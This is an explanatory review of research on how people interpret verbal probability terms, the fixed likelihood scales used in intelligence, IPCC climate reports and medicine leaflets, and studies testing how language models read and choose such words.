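How people interpret a probability word depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common the event is in general. In an example from Wallsten and Budescu, people take "probable" to mean a higher chance of snow in the mountains of North Carolina in December than in October. The effect appears even among American weather forecasters, who officially use "chance" for a 30% to 50% probability of rain. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, asked forecasters to interpret the word in medical cases. On average, the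 forecasters read "chance" as 39% when it was about a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, which is common, and as 18% when it was about a flu shot having life-threatening effects, which is rare.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the listener wants to know. If a friend says that snow is "probable" in October, a listener deciding whether to pack boots should combine the friend's word with what she knows about October, but she should ignore her own knowledge if she only wants to know what the friend thinks. A chatbot user usually wants to know whether the answer is right, so it is reasonable that her reading of "probably" depends on how plausible the answer already seemed. But this means a hedge does less to warn her about a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

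The severity of an event can also affect the number people attach to a probability word. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what number a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. On average, people gave higher numbers for the more serious conditions. One possible reason is that people expect doctors to soften bad news and adjust for it.

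Severity is hard to separate from base rate in medicine because serious illnesses tend to be rarer. Rarity lowers the number people assign to a probability word, while severity raises it. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, ran three studies that varied severity separately from base rate and still found that severity had a systematic effect. The effect may not hold for everyone, since Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which cancer patients read the same words similarly whether the side effect was illness or death.

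Context also influences which words people choose. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people were given a numerical risk of catching malaria on a trip and described it in words. Those who thought the trip was to Calcutta chose stronger words than those who thought it was to Honolulu, and later remembered the number as higher. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber found that how certain an event felt varied with context even when people were given experts' numerical forecasts. So adding "75%" to an answer makes the model's reported confidence precise, but how sure the reader feels can still vary.

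### Words that point one way or the other

Two phrases can suggest similar probabilities but draw a reader's attention to different things. "There is a small chance that the train is late" draws attention to reasons why it might be late, while "It is doubtful that the train is late" draws attention to reasons why it probably isn't. Psychologists call this the direction of a phrase, an idea that comes from Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun. In *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003) tested whether they could predict a phrase's direction using only the curve that shows how well the phrase describes each probability.

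A rating task records only the number, so it would show little difference between "There's a small chance this drug interacts with yours" and "It's doubtful that this drug interacts with yours." But a chatbot user might ask a pharmacist after reading the first and not bother after reading the second.

People also give less precise numbers for negative probability phrases. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Smithson and colleagues that found this effect separately from any shift in the average, and a later study that found the same in a larger sample of the general public. To help readers agree on what it means, a chatbot would therefore do better to say what is likely than what is unlikely, when it can choose.

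### Knowledge and chance

"I am fairly sure the Suez Canal opened in 1869" and "it is likely to rain tomorrow" express different kinds of uncertainty. The canal's opening date is settled, so the only uncertainty is in the speaker's knowledge. Philosophers and statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Tomorrow's rain isn't settled, so even an excellent forecaster can't be sure. Uncertainty that comes from chance in the world is called aleatory.

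Ülkümen and colleagues (2016) found that people take confidence phrases such as "I am almost certain" to be mainly about the speaker's knowledge, and likelihood phrases such as "I believe it is almost certain" to be mainly about chance (cited in Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*).

A stated probability doesn't show how sure the speaker is of it. Someone can be sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who doesn't know whether the coin is fair might also say 50%, but a few dozen tosses could change her mind.

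The distinction helps a reader judge whether looking something up would remove the doubt. If a chatbot writes "I'm fairly sure the canal opened in 1869", the user can check the date. If it writes "it is likely that the treatment will work", checking may only confirm that the treatment works for most people. A chatbot that is unsure of the date but writes "it is likely that the canal opened in 1869" could make it sound as if nobody knows the date for certain, and so discourage the user from looking it up.

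### A baseline from 94 people

Belem and colleagues collected the most useful set of human readings for comparison with language models. They wanted to know what people think a speaker means, without the influence of people's own knowledge of the topic. So they wrote 60 statements that nobody could check and combined them with invented speakers and 14 phrases, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". A participant might read "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and then give the probability from Maria's point of view, in steps of five from 0 to 100.

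Each of 94 American participants rated 28 sentences, two for each phrase, giving 188 answers per phrase. The researchers had excluded five people whose answers bore almost no relation to the overall order of the phrases, which slightly raises the agreement on order. As in earlier studies, the most common answer rose steadily with the strength of the phrase. But people often disagreed on the number. On average, the most common answer to a phrase accounted for only 27.6% of responses. A typical person's answer matched 17.6% of the group's, compared with about 5% for an answer picked at random from the 21 options. A person's average reading of a phrase differed from the group's by about 9 points.

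Another 89 people did the same task with statements known to be true or false, half of each, such as that the planet nearest the sun is Mercury or that it is Mars. Agreement with the baseline fell only slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%. So people asked what a speaker believes can mostly set aside what they know, at least for simple facts. Belem and colleagues then gave language models the same sentences and compared their answers with those of the 94 people.

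All 14 phrases on the scale describe likelihood, so it doesn't cover other things a chatbot writes, such as "I think", "I'm sure" or plain statements. All the participants were native English speakers living in the United States. They judged what Maria believed, not whether she was right, so the results describe how people interpret stated confidence. Perceived confidence could still be quite different.

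### Stakes, conversation and a known speaker

Rating tasks like these leave out much of the context in which people normally read hedges. Belem and colleagues paid participants $2 whatever they answered, and nothing depended on whether Maria's boss had two pets. A person deciding whether to take a second painkiller has a reason to think harder about what "probably safe" means, and might ask a follow-up question, which the participants couldn't do.

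Participants in these studies read one sentence at a time. In a conversation, a hedge gets part of its meaning from the plain statements around it and from what the speaker could have said instead. A list of phrases shows readers some of those alternatives, which changes the results. Wallsten and Budescu cite a study in which people agreed more about the meanings of 19 phrases when the phrases were listed in order than when they were listed at random. A chatbot user sees a single "probably" without a list, so surveys that print the phrases in order may overstate how much users agree.

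In two experiments that Wallsten and Budescu describe, people who received a forecast in words generally read it as closer to 50% than the sender had meant. If the same holds for chatbots, people would read a model's "almost certain" or "highly unlikely" as less confident than intended, even if the model used and interpreted those phrases the same way.

Finally, the speakers in Belem and colleagues' study were random names, and each participant saw a name only once, so participants could not learn whether a speaker exaggerated or was careful. The experiments with mock witnesses showed that people do adjust to a speaker's record, so a regular chatbot user may no longer read "almost certain" as 94%.

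## Institutional practice: fixed scales in intelligence, climate science and medicine

Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and drug regulators publish so many uncertain judgements that they can't leave each reader to decide what "likely" means. They have all drawn up fixed scales, official lists that tie each probability word to a range of numbers. Researchers have since tested whether readers interpret the words as the scales define them.

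### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint forecast, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds.

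Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the sentence's wording without noticing that they disagreed about the probability. In a survey the CIA published, analysts most often put "serious possibility" at 60% and policy officers at 70%, but only about half of each group came within ten points of its most common answer.

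Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway. So they started again from the numbers and kept five levels:

| Term | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
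| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent kept "possible" off this list. He wanted analysts to use it only for important things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate. He also wanted them never to pair it with an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". This would have avoided the split readings of "possible" that laboratory studies later found.

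Kent also noticed that stacked hedges can be ambiguous. On his list, "we believe" and "likely" both stood for about 75%, so a literal reader of "we believe it is likely" could multiply them and get 56%. Kent thought that "likely" should express the odds and "we believe" should not change them. When a chatbot writes "I think it was probably 1869", its reader faces the same ambiguity but has no rule for resolving it.

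Kent never got his chart adopted. Some of his colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought artificial definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss a carefully defined meaning however hard the writer worked. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

### Today's intelligence scales

American analysts now have to use the fixed scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, whose current version is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

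| US term | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
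| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales are similar but not interchangeable. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British Yardstick also has gaps between its ranges, and 50% falls in one of them, so it has no term for an even chance.

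The American scale happens to suit the reader described earlier, who should check any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. She can act on "very likely" and check anything marked "likely". A reader with higher stakes, who needs to be 98% sure, would get much less help, because even "almost certain" starts at 95%.

Both governments restrict other wording. American analysts can use either of two sets of terms, but if they mix the sets they must note that corresponding terms mean the same thing. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who depart from the Yardstick should explain what they mean.

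The British government prefers words to percentages because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look too precise. Dhami and Mandel (2021) reviewed the research in *Words or numbers* and favoured numbers. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that some readers handle them badly, but they think training can reduce both problems, whereas words are inherently vague.

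### Why likelihood and confidence are separate

The American and British scales describe how likely something is. Analysts in both countries also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. "Confidence" here has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this subject. It describes how good the basis for the judgement is, given the sources, the reasoning and how fast the situation is changing.

Two judgements can both put the chance of an invasion at 70%. If one rests on several independent sources and the other on a single report from a new informant, the second is more likely to change next week. A policymaker who can wait might hold off in the second case, but one who must decide now faces the same 70% chance in both.

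According to a National Intelligence University paper that the US government released in 2024 and that covers events up to April 2019, American analysts rarely stated explicit confidence levels before the 2000s. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, used them without explaining them. Congress then required reviewers to check how analysts expressed uncertainty, and a 2007 directive told analysts to state their confidence but didn't define it. Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow sentences that mixed likelihood with confidence. Since 2015, analysts haven't been allowed to put the two in the same sentence.

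The same facts, such as the quality of the sources, usually affect analysts' ratings of both likelihood and confidence. A university paper gives the example "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", followed by a statement that the analysts have low confidence in this. The combination makes no sense, because an analyst with a weak basis for a judgement shouldn't be almost certain of it. The paper also suggests that analysts tend to rate their confidence as "moderate" by default, which makes the rating about as useful as a routine disclaimer.

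In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried having its analysts give a percentage for the chance that a judgement was right and a separate letter for their confidence in the sources. According to the CIA, the agency used the percentages in two of its main product lines, partly because the White House was unhappy with the quality of its intelligence. The agency later dropped the trial.

### Do readers use the scale?

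A scale helps only if readers apply it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether they do with 924 people online, using the terms from Directive 203. One group read sentences with the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click to open the full table or hover over a term to see its range, and a control group got no numbers.

Only putting the numbers in brackets made a substantial difference. With the brackets, people's answers matched the official meanings 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% in the control group. This suggests that few readers would benefit if chatbot designers put the number behind a link or a tooltip to keep answers tidy.

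### The two climate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also has a likelihood scale and a separate confidence scale. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the likelihood terms as follows:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
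| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These ranges overlap, while those in the intelligence scales meet only at the boundaries. The overlap makes a statement hard to prove wrong, since an author who thinks something has a 97% chance can correctly call it "likely". But a reader who follows Grice's reasoning will assume the author would have written "very likely" if the evidence had supported it, and will take "likely" to mean something like 75%.

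Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). The previous guidance, from 2005, tied each confidence level to a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the numbers and told authors that confidence is not a probability. If authors give a likelihood without mentioning confidence, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high.

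Two other IPCC rules are relevant to chatbots. Authors may state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, so readers can take a plain statement in an IPCC report as a sign that its authors judged the evidence that strong. Authors must also not use "about as likely as not" when they have no idea whether a claim is true, because calling it 50–50 would suggest that the evidence points equally in both directions.

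Kause and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Levels and Likelihood Terms in IPCC Reports*, surveyed IPCC authors and found that physical scientists knew the guidance on these terms better and followed it more often than other experts. The probabilities that the surveyed authors gave for the likelihood terms only partly matched the official ranges. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, studied three later IPCC reports and found that the use of confidence terms continued to rise.

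### How the public reads the climate scale

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that people's readings of IPCC sentences differed from the official meanings even when they could consult the official table. The follow-up, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages.

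*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the larger study, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated what probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group had the official table of probability ranges, while the other saw the range inside every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

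In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the authors had meant. Numbers inside the sentence helped, as this table of the share of estimates that fell within the official range shows:

| Term | With the table | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

The numbers helped most with the strongest terms. They also made readings more alike across languages, which matters for a chatbot with users in many countries. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations varied more than British readers' and were further from the IPCC's meanings.

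Even so, most people who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" gave an estimate that didn't fit it. Some may have mixed in their own doubts about climate science, though they were asked what the sentence meant.

Budescu also argues that the IPCC chose the wrong ranges. He and his colleagues asked people what the same four terms meant in daily use, and built a new scale from the American answers. When they tested it on the British and Australian answers to the IPCC sentences, about 40% of the estimates fell within the new ranges, against 26% for the official ones. Part of this gain is probably because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were wider, and so included more answers. Budescu recommends ranges that don't overlap, with the numbers always beside the word, and the option of a narrower range, such as "likely (65–75%)", when the evidence allows.

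The IPCC hasn't taken this up. Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) reported mixed reactions from IPCC authors. One urged the panel to consider the study carefully, while another saw no need for change, because none of the policymakers at a recent launch had seriously objected to the wording. Governments approve the summaries of these reports line by line, so those policymakers, unlike the public, had helped to negotiate the text. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing written for workshops in February 2026 but not endorsed by the panel, still cites the 2010 guidance.

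### What "unlikely" suggests

A word can lead readers to the wrong conclusion even when its assigned range is right. Kent had already noted that describing a 30% chance of something important as "unlikely" would sound more dismissive than the analyst intended.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 people, on how people interpret phrases such as "unlikely". In one experiment, 481 British participants read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They gave the two phrases similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19% respectively. But 97% of those who read "unlikely" explained it with a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". When an imagined scientist called a temperature rise "unlikely"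 at a round-table discussion, 48% thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

In a later experiment, a bare range of "10–33%" had a similar effect to "a small probability". It drew attention to the chance that the event would happen and led people to think that more scientists agreed with the forecast. People were almost equally concerned about the forecast whichever wording they read, so it isn't clear that a better phrase would change what they do.

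### Side effects

European regulators use a third kind of scale in the leaflets that come with medicines. It describes how many of the people who take a medicine get a particular side effect:

| Term | People affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | More than 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

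In everyday speech, something that happens to 2 people in 100 isn't common. In *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients about the Side Effects of Medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) tested how patients interpret the official words for how often side effects occur. They gave 120 patients on statins, which lower cholesterol, a statement about either constipation (a side effect in 2.5% of patients) or pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas (0.04%). Half of the patients read the official word for the side effect's frequency and half read the percentage. All of them then estimated how likely the side effect was.

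| Side effect | True rate | Average estimate after the word | Average estimate after the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

People who read the word "common" overestimated the risk about 14-fold. Giving the number instead greatly reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Each average comes from only about 30 people, and for a risk as small as 0.04% a few very high guesses can raise the average a lot, so the exact ratios matter less than the gap between the columns. Patients who read the words also thought worse of the medicine, and some patients in that position might stop taking a drug that protects them from a heart attack.

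Leaflets now follow a European Medicines Agency template that gives the frequency next to the word, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". This is better than the word alone, but it gives only the top of the range, so a patient would read "up to 1 in 10" for constipation that affects 1 in 40. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016), in *Combined Verbal and Numerical Expressions Increase Perceived Risk of Medicine Side-Effects*, found that people who saw the word and the number together thought side effects more likely than people who saw only the number.

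Adding numbers to words brought readers closer to the intended meaning in the climate experiments, while adding words to numbers took them further from it in this experiment. The results are consistent because a number only partly corrects the impression a misleading word gives, so leaving the word out is better still.

### One headache, four labels

If a medicine gives 3% of patients a headache, the intelligence, climate and medical scales each use a different label for the chance that a particular patient will get one. All three labels change if the figure is 30%.

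| Scale | 3% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | Almost no chance | Unlikely |
| UK intelligence | Remote chance | Unlikely |
| IPCC | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| European leaflets | Common | Very common |

The scales differ because the same probability can be high in one field and low in another. For a medicines regulator, 3% is high because many side effects affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. For an intelligence analyst or a climate scientist judging whether one thing will happen, 3% is very low. Readers usually see only one of these scales at a time, but a chatbot can summarise a medicine leaflet and a climate report in the same conversation. If it copied the wording of each, it would call a 3% risk "common" and a 9% risk "very unlikely" without telling the reader that the words came from different scales.

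### What a chatbot could borrow

The most transferable finding is that a chatbot using a probability word should put the number in the same sentence and choose a word whose ordinary meaning fits that number. A short list of words with separate ranges would also let regular users learn the difference between "likely" and "very likely".

A chatbot could also state the likelihood and the evidence for it separately, as in "about 70%, but I'm relying on one news report". Describing the evidence plainly would probably work better than adding a second rating, since intelligence analysts have had trouble with labels such as "moderate confidence".

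Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down a separate assessment before the discussion starts. This is similar to sampling repeated answers from one model, though those answers are much less independent than the views of different scientists.

Other parts of institutional practice don't carry over to AI so easily, beginning with how institutions train and check their writers. Heads of US intelligence agencies must give analysts annual training in the standards and review samples of their work. Developers can train a model to use a list of words, and some have tried attaching fixed phrases to measured confidence, but choosing the right word requires a reliable probability. The IPCC workshop briefing states that AI cannot assign the panel's confidence or likelihood ratings, citing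 a tendency towards overconfidence in general-purpose models. Researchers can measure overconfidence and developers can reduce it, so this argument supports "should not yet" better than "cannot".

Policymakers who get intelligence reports every week can also learn the scale, because it stays the same from one report to the next, whereas someone who asks a chatbot one question about a rash will never see a glossary and may use a different chatbot tomorrow. The UK's Defence Intelligence faced a similar problem when it began posting assessments of the war in Ukraine on Twitter, and it published an infographic giving the numbers behind terms such as "realistic possibility". Wintle and colleagues' results suggest that the numbers would have helped readers more inside the posts.

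An IPCC report also takes three to four years to produce, and its authors must respond to every outside comment on their drafts. A chatbot's answer reaches its reader within seconds, and nobody checks first whether "likely" is the right word. The reader can ask what odds the word was meant to convey, as the State Department official asked Kent. Kent gave his own honest figure, but colleagues who had approved the same phrase had meant very different odds. A chatbot will also give a number on request, but that number may have played no part in the choice of the original word.

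## Model tests: how language models read and choose probability words

To find out whether models and people mean the same thing by probability words, researchers give models much the same tasks that people do in laboratory studies. In some tests, the model gives the number that fits a phrase, and in others it gives the phrase that fits a number.

In 2022, Sileo and Moens tested whether two small early models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, could tell which of two probability words suited a described scene. The wrong word was always at least 40 percentage points off. The models did about as well as chance, while people were right about 90% of the time.

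### Reading the words

Belem and colleagues gave ten models the sentences about Maria and other invented speakers that their 94 participants had rated. The researchers scored each answer by the share of participants who had given the same number. GPT-4 scored 24.4% and Gemini 25.4%, against 17.6% for a typical participant. Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than the typical participant. The two weakest, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11.1% and 8.1%, and they didn't consistently give higher numbers to stronger phrases.

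Beating the typical participant is easier than it sounds because typical answers score higher. People's answers vary widely, while a model tends to repeat one number near the middle. A model that always reads "likely" as 70% will agree with the group better than most of its members do, but it will misjudge a reader who takes the word to mean 55%.

*A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result with 23 phrases in medical and investment advice. GPT-4's numbers differed from the participants' numbers no more than the participants' numbers differed from one another. But GPT-4 spread its numbers out more. When it put two phrases 50 points apart, people put them about 40 points apart.

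*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found more differences with a stricter test, which compared the full distribution of a model's answers with those of the 123 people in the University of Illinois survey. GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5 on 11. According to Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, the figure is 13 in the published version of the study. GPT-4 matched people's typical answers for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but its typical number for "likely" was 15 points higher than theirs.

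These findings are compatible, since a model can fall well within the human range but above or below its centre. A fifteen-point difference can still matter, because it is enough to make a reader check an answer she could have accepted.

### When the model knows the answer

The main flaw Belem and colleagues found was that the models interpreted the same probability word differently when they could tell whether the statement was true. "Maria believes it is likely that the planet nearest the sun is Mercury" and the same sentence with Mars in place of Mercury attribute the same degree of belief to Maria, so both should get the same number. The six best models gave numbers that were 7.0 points higher, on average, when the statement was true, while people's answers differed only slightly.

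For "possible", the average gap was 49.5 points. With that gap, a model that read the word as 60% in the sentence about Mercury would read it as about 10% in the sentence about Mars, although Maria expressed the same belief both times. Those two readings average 35%, close to the human average of 37%, so a test that mixed true and false statements could miss the problem. People use "possible" to mean either near 0% or near 50%, and the gap is about as wide as the distance between those meanings. The models' information about the planets may have affected which meaning they applied.

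The flaw persisted when Belem and colleagues changed the test. On 400 further statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models still gave higher numbers to true statements than to false ones, by between 6 and 17 points. When three OpenAI models picked answers partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one, the gap was about 11 points for GPT-4o, 12 for GPT-4 and 28 for ChatGPT.

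A model's own knowledge may help a reader judge whether a claim is true, but it can distort the model's report of what someone else thinks. In June 2024 Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines on two invented passages, each describing scientists who thought something "probable". For human-caused climate change, the headline began "Scientists Conclude". For a link between vaccines and autism, it began "Study Suggests Possible Link". The second headline better fits the evidence on vaccines, but it misreports how sure the imagined scientists were. If the model's own belief were wrong or out of date, the same habit would weaken a sound finding, and the reader would attribute the hesitation to the scientists.

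### Nineteen models, eleven words

The models in those studies date from 2024 or earlier. In 2026 Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They presented each probability word without a speaker or a statement, so their results show whether newer models interpret the words in the usual way, but not whether those models still confuse a speaker's belief with their own knowledge.

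The researchers gave each model 11 words, from "impossible" to "certain", and required a single whole number from 0 to 100 in reply. They repeated each question ten times. They specified that 0 meant the event would definitely not happen, because some models had used the scale backwards in trial runs.

On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The models' figure fits only one of the word's two common meanings.

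The models also gave slightly higher numbers than people to most other words, both positive and negative. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, closer to the 100 that exact opposites would give. Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the model assigns to the word.

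Their abstract describes an upward bias for negative words in particular, but the evidence for that is weaker. The models' numbers exceeded the human averages by only 2.1 points more for negative words than for positive words. This difference was borderline significant when the models gave only a number and not significant when they also gave a reason, and the researchers call it suggestive. The human averages also come from studies published by 1990, so people may use the words slightly differently now.

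When the models had to explain their answers in three or four sentences, most gave more consistent numbers across attempts, but the models disagreed more with each other and still gave higher numbers than people did. A few small models lost track of the task. For example, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes put "impossible" at 50%, and once at 90%. Several of the strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became less consistent on "possible", perhaps because writing out their reasoning brought up both meanings of the word. So a user who asks a chatbot to explain what it meant by "possible" may get a different number each time.

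### From number to word and back

A model could interpret probability words sensibly but choose words that don't match its own interpretations. To check for this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word or phrase stood for. If a model turns 72% into "likely" and "likely" into 75%, its error is 3 points.

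Two reference points help to interpret the average error. A model that ignored the question and always came back with 50% would be off by 25 points on average. At the other extreme, even a perfectly consistent model loses some precision if it has only a few numbers to return. If it has $k$ evenly spaced numbers, each one covers a band $100/k$ points wide, and the average distance from a point in the band to its middle is a quarter of that width:

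$$\text{smallest possible average error} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
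| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

The best models did very well. By the same formula, even perfect use of a five-word list, such as Sherman Kent's, would lose at least 5 points on average. GPT-5.5 lost less than that. Four small models did worse than always answering 50%, and Mistral 7B was statistically no better than chance at turning words back into numbers. Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same company, although each comparison involves only a few models.

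The models also differed in consistency. When the researchers gave them the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose the same word, while Gemma 4 8B chose about three different ones.

A small error shows only that a model agrees with itself, not that it agrees with its readers.

### Putting risks into words

In practice, models more often have to describe data than a single percentage. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 sets of 20 measurements and asked how likely it was that the next one would fall in some range. In one example, 12 of 20 heights were below 99, and the answer choices ran from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all four of their measures of consistency but was far from perfect.

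Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models a harder version of the task. Each prompt contained 100 simulated probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, presented as a forecasting system's repeated estimates of the same risk. The forecasts were about floods, cancer, severe allergic reactions, bets, restaurants or the northern lights. The model had to choose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how uncertain the forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Intelligence analysts similarly rate likelihood and confidence separately.

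The researchers' main score, which they call calibration, measures whether a model used stronger words for higher numbers, not whether it was accurate. A perfect score is 1, and models lose points for words they never used. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96. It chose the same word every time it was given the same prompt, and its words were on average within 8 points of the values that experts attach to them. Qwen3-32B came next with 0.78, and most of the smaller models scored much lower.

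For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly defaulted to "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", much as intelligence analysts tend to rate their confidence as "moderate". The models did no better when they were given the summary figures instead of having to work them out from the 100 values. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty finding the words, not with the statistics.

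The test probably exaggerates this weakness, because the simulated forecasts were all fairly precise. For an event with about an even chance, the standard deviation of the 100 values (their typical distance from the average) ranged from less than 2 points to about 7. "Highly uncertain" hardly describes any of these forecasts, yet a model scored lower if it never used that phrase. When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance of each forecast (the square of the standard deviation), GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. That is still well below its score for likelihood, so the models seem to handle words for likelihood better than words for how firm an estimate is.

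This study also complicates the warning about side effects. Because models give high numbers to probability words, Petridis and colleagues inferred that people will underestimate the risks models describe. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues looked at the words models chose and found the opposite tendency, with all nine models overstating likelihood on average relative to expert scales, although GPT-5.4 did so by only one point. The studies may disagree partly because one used ordinary people's averages and the other used expert scales. But the disagreement also shows the risk of guessing how a model chooses words from how it reads them.

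### Other languages

Most of these tests used English. Tang and colleagues also gave their phrases to models in Chinese, and describe the overall effect of switching languages as minor, but it was large for some phrases. GPT-4's typical number for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between the two languages, and its number for "we doubt" differed by 40. GPT-3.5's number for "we doubt" differed by 65. One possible reason for the gap on "we doubt" is that the common Chinese verb *huáiyí* can mean either "doubt", which implies a low probability, or "suspect", which implies a high one.

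ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the human survey on 12 of the 17 phrases. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because the survey was in English, and Chinese readers of climate reports interpret these words differently from British readers. A model that gives different numbers in Chinese might be following Chinese usage correctly, but only a comparison with Chinese readers could show whether it is.

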